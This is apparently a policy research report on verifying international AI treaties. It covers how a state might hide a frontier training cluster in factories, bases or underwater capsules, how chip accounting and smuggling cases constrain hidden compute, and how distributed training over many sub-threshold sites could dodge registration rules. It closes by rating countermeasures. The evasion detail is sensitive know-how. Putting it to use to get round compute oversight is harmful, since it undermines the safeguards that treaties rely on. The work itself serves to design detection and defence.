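In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) rate putting the chips inside an ordinary industrial building as easier than building underground or under water, because deliveries and staff would look unremarkable and there would be little unusual construction. They accept that observers might find such a site more easily once it was running. Using a factory that already gives off a lot of heat would make it harder to find. An analyst could still compare the building's power supply and cooling with what it appears to produce, and a large mismatch,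 such as a warehouse with as much cooling as a steelworks, would justify a visit.

A military base offers guards, closed airspace and a ready excuse for secrecy, but rival intelligence services already watch bases closely. Open-source researchers have found Chinese missile silos in commercial images, though those silos had a distinctive appearance that a computer hall inside a large base might lack.

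Some have speculated that a huge new military complex in Beijing could house a secret AI project. No public evidence shows any AI computing there. The size of a complex is poor evidence either way, because command centres and bunkers also take up space. Cooling equipment or power lines far beyond the needs of a headquarters would be a better reason for suspicion.

### Under water

The seabed hides a building and provides unlimited cold water. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could covertly train a model in a data centre there with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

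Existing underwater data centres are much smaller than a frontier training cluster. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, in a steel capsule that drew 0.24 MW. A training cluster of the size Teague and colleagues considered would need 150 to 200 MW. That would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and nobody has verifiably run a capsule that powerful under water.

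The main difficulty is repairs rather than power or cooling, since undersea cables already carry loads of a gigawatt or more. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

Technicians often fix these problems by unplugging a network part or cleaning dust off a cable. In a sealed capsule, a failed part stays out of use until a ship brings the capsule up. Natick's servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the nitrogen inside the capsule. But nitrogen doesn't protect optical connections in the same way. Teague and colleagues think a state could compensate with many spare chips and connections, but at a high cost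 and with severe delays.

If the state succeeded, other countries might have great difficulty finding the finished site. Optical and radar satellites can't detect objects 30 metres underwater. Teague and colleagues estimate that 150 MW of heat could warm the surface of calm, enclosed water by 0.7 to 2.4°C. In most open coastal water, currents would carry the heat away, and any warming would be too small to distinguish from natural variation.

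Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the site's transformers from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, which would usually mean placing them inside the other state's territorial waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations produce a similar hum, so an underwater drone with sonar would probably be needed to confirm the discovery. Teague and colleagues suggest that a treaty could provide for permanent microphones and regular drone surveys.

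Construction would be much easier to notice. Making large pressure-resistant capsules takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can design and build. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that such a site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify any that switch off their transmitters. Ships would also have to keep returning to the site during training, unless the state had built in enough spare equipment to avoid repairs.

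Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a much less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. This is plausible, but they analyse the underwater case in detail and give the alternatives on land only a paragraph. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment needs more research, so the hiding places that seem most practical are also poorly studied.

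## Following the chips and the money

A state might hide a data centre from satellites by putting it inside a mine or a factory, but it would still have to get the chips. Few companies can make frontier AI chips, and most of them publish information about their sales. Observers can therefore estimate how many chips exist and subtract those they can trace to an owner. The remainder is the most that all hidden facilities combined could contain.

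### Made, traced and left over

Koopmanschap and Barten do this subtraction with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

| Group | H100-equivalents | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | 15,700,000 | Mostly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle |
| China | 1,120,000 | Chinese companies that bought through official channels |
| Other | 3,360,000 | Smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, laboratories, unidentified buyers |
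| Total | 20,200,000 | |

The 20.2 million "chips" are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* builds the total from company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The figures are least reliable for Amazon and most reliable for Nvidia, because Nvidia has disclosed how many of its recent chips it shipped.

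The supply of parts provides a check on reported chip production. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* estimates how much high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and cutting-edge silicon the chips should have used. Only three companies make this memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the packaging, so a large batch of unreported chips would leave parts unaccounted for in a few suppliers' records.

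Counting chips covers much more of the world's computing capacity than listing supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI counted chips and traced 78% of capacity to named owners, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

### Why the remainder is only a ceiling

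Most of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents are probably in ordinary use. The Chinese 1.12 million are missing from the first row only because Epoch AI hasn't divided them among companies. The "other" group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, the largest of which, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres. At the ratios of power to computing capacity for Colossus 2 and for actual H100s, that is roughly 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of the group. Government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though some overlap with the cloud companies.

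Some of the remainder isn't running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take months to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract broken or retired chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be about two-thirds as large as Colossus 2, so the public accounts alone can't rule out a very large secret site. The case against one has to rest on the power and staff it would need and the heat it would give off.

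The limit also depends on the total being right. For most chips, the high end of Epoch AI's range is about twice the low end. These errors partly cancel when added together, but if the total were even 10% too low, another 2 million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for. The limit also applies only to hidden facilities, because a chip in a declared Google data centre counts as traced, whatever it is computing.

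These figures are also nearly a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.5 million H100-equivalents were added that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that held through 2026, sales that year would be about 34 million H100-equivalents, and the total stock would be near 54 million. About 12 million of those would be untraced if the untraced share stayed the same. Unless tracing improves, the untraced amount therefore grows with the market. The AI Futures Project's hope of finding 98.5% of all chips depends on governments using declarations and inspectors to trace a far larger share than this.

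### Chips that did disappear

Smuggling tests the method because it shows how many chips can go unaccounted for even when a government is trying to prevent it. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, expected smugglers to bring hundreds of chips into China in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand.

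The trade then grew much larger. The think tank's later study, CNAS (2025), estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median number of chips would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started with the publicly alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for possibly false allegations and cases nobody had noticed, giving a median of 530,000. The second estimated the black market inside China at 700,000 by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold.

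The first calculation depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10% to 80%. The result varies eightfold across that range. Two unproven cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the alleged total.

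Epoch AI's second calculation uses much of CNAS's method, so the rough agreement between the two organisations is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI then averaged its two results, which narrowed the range. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent.

Other analysts think the trade is larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be between 1.2 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip models, but the figure covers most of an additional year of smuggling. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip trade and keeps much of its evidence private.

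All these estimates fall below the ceiling. Most of the smuggled chips left through smaller companies and middlemen, so they would appear in the "other" group, and 660,000 is about a fifth of that group. The accounts gave a correct maximum, but an analyst with only the accounts couldn't have told whether smugglers had taken a fifth of the group or none of it.

The chips were also enough for six clusters the size of Grok 4's, and more than the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario needs. But they went to many buyers. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. That is an average of about 3,200 chips per data centre, or roughly 4 MW of computing equipment at each if they were all H100s. A state that wanted to train one large model would have to gather chips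 like these in one place or train across many sites.

A covert project's chips might also be harder to count than those sold on the black market. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so dealers advertise, and reporters can call them to ask about prices. A government buying for itself would have no reason to advertise.

### How the cases came to light

Investigators found the largest cases by comparing what a company bought with what it could plausibly use. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro over $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. The indictment alleges that the Asian company buying the servers had no capacity to store or use so many, and that most went on to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the accused allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. If so, a site visit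 can fail unless inspectors check that each machine is genuine.

The indictment specifically describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware within about two years. The shipments contained at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, roughly the size of Grok 4's cluster.

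Nobody has proved that these chips went to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told congressional investigators on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. By the end of the 11-hour interview, Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a senior Democrat quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

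The government was slow to act on its concerns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) says the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The authorities confirmed a criminal investigation only in November 2026. Between the first concerns and that announcement, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have repeated Grok 4's training several times.

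Smaller cases are more common. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes prosecutions of eleven people since November 2025, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case the first sale was legal, and front companies and brokers later diverted the chips. A register of first buyers would have recorded all these sales correctly but would not have shown where the chips went next.

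Customs records can expose what happens after the first sale, because two countries record each shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case.

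Such gaps can arise without any crime. Nanos and colleagues note that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that travels through a third country produces a mismatch. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers. But the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per machine, far too much for ordinary servers. The analysts estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

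Documents that name particular chips reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement notices and Asian shipping data. It found 56 restricted chips that universities had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. This is a tiny part of a trade worth billions, and covers only buyers who left a public record. Such documents help investigators find out who has the chips, but customs totals are better at showing that a large number have gone missing.

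### Chips made at home

The subtraction works best when a state buys its chips from foreign companies. A state with its own chip factories could divert part of their output before anyone counted it, and those chips would not pass through customs.

China is the main example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing, at least when measured by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia does worldwide in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

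Even 4% of Nvidia's total could matter to a covert project. Four percent of the roughly 34 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 is just under 1.4 million. Huawei's true figure must be lower, since Google, Amazon and AMD made many of those 34 million. But if Huawei secretly produced 50% more than outsiders estimated, the extra could still be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doesn't count other Chinese designers, and its packaging and silicon checks cover TSMC's factories, not Chinese ones.

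Memory is a better place to look. If Huawei depends on foreign memory, its suppliers' records show the maximum number of chips it could have made in secret. That check will weaken if Chinese companies learn to make enough good memory themselves.

Domestic chips also make the building harder to hide. At the power ratios of Horinger and Colossus 2, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW with Huawei's chips and 84 MW with the best Nvidia ones. A state would have to choose between foreign chips, which leave a sales record abroad, and domestic chips, which need about 2.5 times as much power.

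Estimates of China's total computing vary too much to reveal a missing cluster. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million covers only official purchases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes smuggled chips and rented cloud computing, and estimates about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, thirty times the size of Grok 4's cluster.

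Chinese data do little to narrow this uncertainty. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and because information about the country's computing is generally opaque. To subtract known chips from total production in China, an inspector would need the factories' production records and a way to check them.

### What the chips cost

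Governments can also look for a hidden project by tracking spending. The Super Micro servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI says that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. A complete data centre also needs a building and power equipment. With these included, Stargate Abilene's $32 billion works out at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent.

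| H100-equivalents | Servers at the maker's price | Servers on the black market | Complete site at Abilene's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $180 million | $270–350 million | $310 million |
| 100,000 | $1.8 billion | $2.7–3.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $18 billion | $27–35 billion | $31 billion |

These are rough figures for recent chips bought in bulk. A buyer who can only get older chips pays more for the same computing. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Concealing a site would also cost money, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

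A private-sector company would find it hard to hide even the middle row. Listed companies have to report their spending to investors, and many developers borrow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors part-own some data centres through joint ventures or single-project companies, and that owners may use a site as security for a loan. Investors and lenders want to know what they are paying for. Lenders can also react quickly to suspicion. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that banks have put loans on hold for Southeast Asian projects connected with Chinese tenants.

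A state can pay for a training site without borrowing and can classify the budget. China's announced defence budget was roughly $250 billion in 2025. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about 1.2% of that, spread over the construction period, and foreign analysts would have little chance of noticing. A site ten times larger would cost about 12%. The government could still call the site something else, such as a civilian cloud service, but it would have to take the money from other programmes or explain a large increase. Democracies can hide spending too. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budget, which exceeds $100 billion a year, but not what most of it buys.

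Even if a state hides its chip purchases in its own budget, buying from abroad leaves records outside its control. The seller records the revenue, a shipper moves the goods, and a customs office usually writes down their value. These records may name a front company, but that company then has to look like a business that needs billions of dollars of chips. Megaspeed drew attention partly because it was new and had become the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

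The American government is now asking for more information before chips are exported. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Licensing should make implausible customers easier to spot, but it won't help much when the customer seems plausible or a state already has the chips.

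A large order becomes easier to hide as the market grows. An order for a million H100-equivalents would have been about 7% of the total sold in 2025, but would be about 3% in 2026. An order for 100,000 would be only 0.3% in 2026, which is less than some ordinary cloud companies buy.

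## Spreading a training run over many small sites

A large site is easier to notice than a small one, whether by its power lines, rooftops or chip deliveries. A developer who wanted to avoid notice might therefore put chips in many small buildings and have them train one model together. Until recently this would have been impractically slow, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

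### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups average their changes after every step to keep the copies identical. A large model needs hundreds of billions of changes per step, and a run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

Most homes and offices lack the fast links that data centres have for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, and a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

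### Averaging less often

Low-communication training lets each group take many steps alone between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. All groups start with the same model. Each trains its own copy for a set number of steps, then measures how far each parameter has moved from its starting value. The groups average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and repeat the process. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts the amount sent by a factor of 500, and in Google DeepMind's tests this did little harm to the model.

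The groups can also send less data at each exchange. The main example is Covenant-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Each group sent only its largest changes, heavily rounded, and saved the remainder to add to later exchanges (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). That came to about 2 gigabytes per group, instead of about 290 for a full set of changes.

This saving has a cost. The copies drift apart while they train separately, and an average of several good models isn't always a good model. Rahman compares training to walking downhill: if two copies descend parallel valleys, their average may be on the hill between them. The loss grows with the number of groups. According to Epoch AI, experiments suggest that eight groups need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to produce an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, then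 for *N* groups:

computing needed, compared with one group = 1.5^(log₈ *N*)

For 10,000 groups, this comes to about six times as much. Larger models may lose less. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 404*, describes tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters in which DiLoCo did better than ordinary training while using less than a hundredth of the communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites this as a sign that such methods might remain competitive as models grow. But nobody has published a test with close to 10,000 groups.

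### Linking a few very large sites

Large AI companies already spread training over several sites, because few places can supply them with several gigawatts. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of its data centres working on a single training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that the Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are about 700 miles apart and that each has hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it got from a single data centre.

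Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how companies could spread a training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's over 23 American sites of 300 to 800 MW each, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. With enough fibre, the sites could exchange data at every step, as in ordinary training, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the sites and their chips.

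Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Meta, for example, credits its recent Muse models to Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale cluster (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Prometheus*). But Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres.

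Linking campuses doesn't hide them. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example would draw 300 MW, thirty times the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. But linking does weaken any rule that considers one site at a time, because the largest campus no longer limits the largest run. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) reports that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, divided among clusters too small for frontier work. Together, those clusters would slightly exceed what Grok 4 needed. Distributed training doesn't add chips, however, as the study points out, so a count of a country's chips still gives an upper limit on what it could train.

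New fibre between sites might also reveal that they work together, but some training methods do not need it. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) says that existing internet links between data centres can provide about that much. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In real tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% across a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

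### What people have trained over the internet

To avoid notice, an evader would need smaller sites and ordinary internet connections. The model Covenant-72B is the best evidence of what these can do. Covenant AI announced it in March 2026, after more than 70 participants had contributed to the training, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a typical site was closer to a small server room than to a home computer.

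The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total and a twentieth of the European Union's threshold. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differed in their data and training methods. Still, a model of this size lost little from being trained over the internet, compared with a data-centre model from 2023.

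No larger runs have followed. Each run's size in the table is an estimate based on its parameters and training tokens, except for Covenant-72B's, which is the published total.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

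Most of the 330 contributors to Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (2026) describes, used consumer chips. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a comparable group of H100s in one place. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training it after two days to save money. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a demonstration that the system works and reports about 65% of a data centre's training speed. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-parameter successor to Covenant-72B, but no completed run has appeared.

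Conventional training on a small budget has reached a larger scale. Marin, an open research project, began a run in August 2026, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives its expected length as about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, 2026) puts the run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on eleven racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's total compute. The racks have about 1,800 H100-equivalents and would need about 1.5 MW at Colossus 2's ratio of power to H100-equivalents. A single room can therefore hold enough chips to exceed the compute of the largest internet run while remaining well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

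In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thought this unlikely to happen within the decade, because volunteer projects would struggle to gather enough chips. The shortage of larger runs since March fits that forecast.

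A state with its own chips wouldn't have to recruit volunteers, so the thousandfold gap is weak evidence of what a state could do. Nobody was trying to hide Covenant-72B, which its developers coordinated on a public blockchain. The run is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show whether a government looking for such a run would find it.

### Thousands of sites too small to notice

Rahman modeled how much training a determined evader could do under much stricter rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty that would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home car chargers. In the model, the evader keeps every site below the registration threshold, uses internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and has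 up to two years.

| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Rule with that threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Worth after all losses (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | About 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column accounts for a problem specific to small sites, which is that they lack the memory to train a very large model. Any amount of computing has a best balance between model size and training data, and an evader limited to a small model ends up training it on far too much data. Splitting one model between sites makes room for more parameters, but the sites then have to exchange data much more often.

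In the 10²⁶ case, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total. About 39% of this survives the losses from training at separate sites, which gives the 10²⁶ in the first column. The poor balance between model and data leaves 21% of that:

2.54 × 10²⁶ × 0.393 × 0.212 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is equivalent to about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, or about 4% of what Grok 4 used. Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's frontier models, but these figures don't support that. Rahman notes that the adjustment is too harsh on models with only a little excess data, since developers often choose smaller models to reduce running costs. In the 10²⁶ case, however, the model gets 51 times as much data as it would at the best balance.

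The 4,700 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s. In one building, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the same chips could do 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about eight days. Keeping every site so small would therefore be an extremely inefficient way to use that many chips. In the 10²⁵ case, the 34 sites would hold about 540 chips in total. Even in one place, these would need less than a megawatt, so splitting them up would help the evader avoid registration but would hardly make them harder to detect by satellite.

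All these figures go far beyond what anyone has tested. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with AI models of at most 16 billion parameters, trained in at most 16 copies. The largest cases involve models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real check, did better than some of Rahman's assumptions, but it used only about 0.2% of the operations in the 10²⁶ case.

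Some of the model's assumptions favour the evader, namely that there is enough good text to train without repetition, which at 10²⁶ FLOP means tens of trillions of tokens, and that all sites finish each round on time. But methods are improving, and a six-month run would still pass the thresholds, according to Rahman. The claim that scattered chips could pass 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore much safer than the exact cost estimate for reaching 10²⁶.

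Splitting a run across a few mid-sized sites may matter more than using linked gigawatt campuses or thousands of tiny sites. An evader could do this if no treaty required small clusters to be registered. At 10 MW each, about ten sites could hold the 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4's run. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, dividing the work this way would lengthen the run from just under five months to between seven and eight. But each site would need a 10 MW power supply and matching cooling, and someone would have to supply 100,000 chips.

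### More sites, more ways to be found

Spreading a training run over more sites makes each site harder to notice but gives investigators more sites to find. Suppose each site had a one in a thousand chance of discovery per year, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance that investigators would find at least one of 34 sites would be under 7%. With 4,700 sites, it would be over 99.9%.

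Finding one site wouldn't necessarily expose the project, since a room with 16 chips could belong to an ordinary business. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an evader could deny doing anything forbidden there. Investigators would have to connect the site to others through its staff, purchases or network traffic.

Maintenance would create more such connections. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 75,000 chips would have about 36 failures a day, spread over thousands of addresses. Google DeepMind's newer method makes repairs less urgent. In simulations with very frequent failures, it kept 88% of the useful work going, compared with 27% for ordinary training. An evader could leave some faults unrepaired, but would then need more chips.

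Rahman expects that a private company couldn't hide purchases worth billions of dollars by dividing them among many small orders. A state could conceal the spending more easily, but it would still need workers at every site to install and maintain the equipment, and any of those workers might reveal the project.

### Which countermeasures might work

Rahman rates six countermeasures according to how well they would work against states and others, and how much they would burden everyone else.

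| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
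| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

No measure gets a high rating against states. Rahman expects a combination of measures to work much better than any one alone. Both the ratings and this expectation are judgements rather than test results.

A chip registry is well suited to detecting scattered training, because scattering a run wastes computing power and the evader needs more chips to make up for it. Governments could also verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known locations, since no reply can travel faster than light. But most existing chips lack the features this requires, and an evader could use older, unregistered chips.

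MIRI's original treaty defined small clusters only by their speed, so a cluster with slow chips but plenty of memory could stay below the limit and still train a fairly large model. The memory limit MIRI now proposes would close this gap by requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI estimated that this would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published the next month, estimates that costs for a 10²⁵ run would rise by about 50%, with the same fivefold increase in sites.

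Those extra sites would make whistleblowers and inspections more useful. Rahman cites inspections of American and Russian nuclear sites, at 18 a year, as a precedent. That rate would be far too low to check thousands of small buildings at random, so inspectors would need a tip. They would also have to visit several sites at once, because a training run that uses newer methods can continue after losing some of its sites.

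Limiting internet speeds would be effective but impractical. In Rahman's model, a limit of 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to impose the limit on nearly everyone, and a state could exempt its own project. Monitoring traffic is even less promising, because most traffic is encrypted and each site could need less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can carry. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about detecting divided workloads, but their method relies on cloud providers' records.

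### Whether this is already a policy problem

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in March 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports their view that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for frontier models, even counting each company's sites together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rented from several of them. Secret sites would still be large, and laying the fibre between them would be conspicuous.

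The argument about ownership has held up well, since spreading a run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. The argument about fibre is weaker after Covenant-72B and Google DeepMind's tests, neither of which needed new cables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

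For now, distributed training threatens the enforcement of low legal thresholds more than the detection of frontier runs. A few dozen well-hidden chips could reach a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but matching Grok 4 would still take a very large number of chips and several substantial sites. Transformer adds that this could change as developers rely more on RL, which needs fewer exchanges between chips than pretraining.

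## Reinforcement learning and falling compute needs

Most estimates of the chips and power needed to train a frontier model assume pretraining, in which thousands of chips must stay closely synchronized. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can run on chips that are less tightly connected. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Both trends could make a secret project harder to detect.

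### How RL divides its work

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, describes a typical reinforcement learning process. One group of chips runs copies of the model, which try to solve the same programming task in different ways. The system scores each attempt, partly on whether the code is correct. A second group of chips adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely, then sends the updated parameters to the first group.

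Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the chips' time, though not necessarily most of the arithmetic. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. But a model generates an attempt one token at a time, so its chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, whereas training can process the whole attempt at once.

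In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. If chips ran at 5% of peak speed when generating attempts and 35% when learning from them, generation would take about 70% of the chip time, even if the developer trained on every attempt.

The two groups can also exchange data less often than chips do in pretraining. An attempt a million tokens long is a few megabytes of text. The model is much larger. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model on which Cursor built Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters, or about a terabyte at one byte each. But the copies can finish many attempts before they need a new version.

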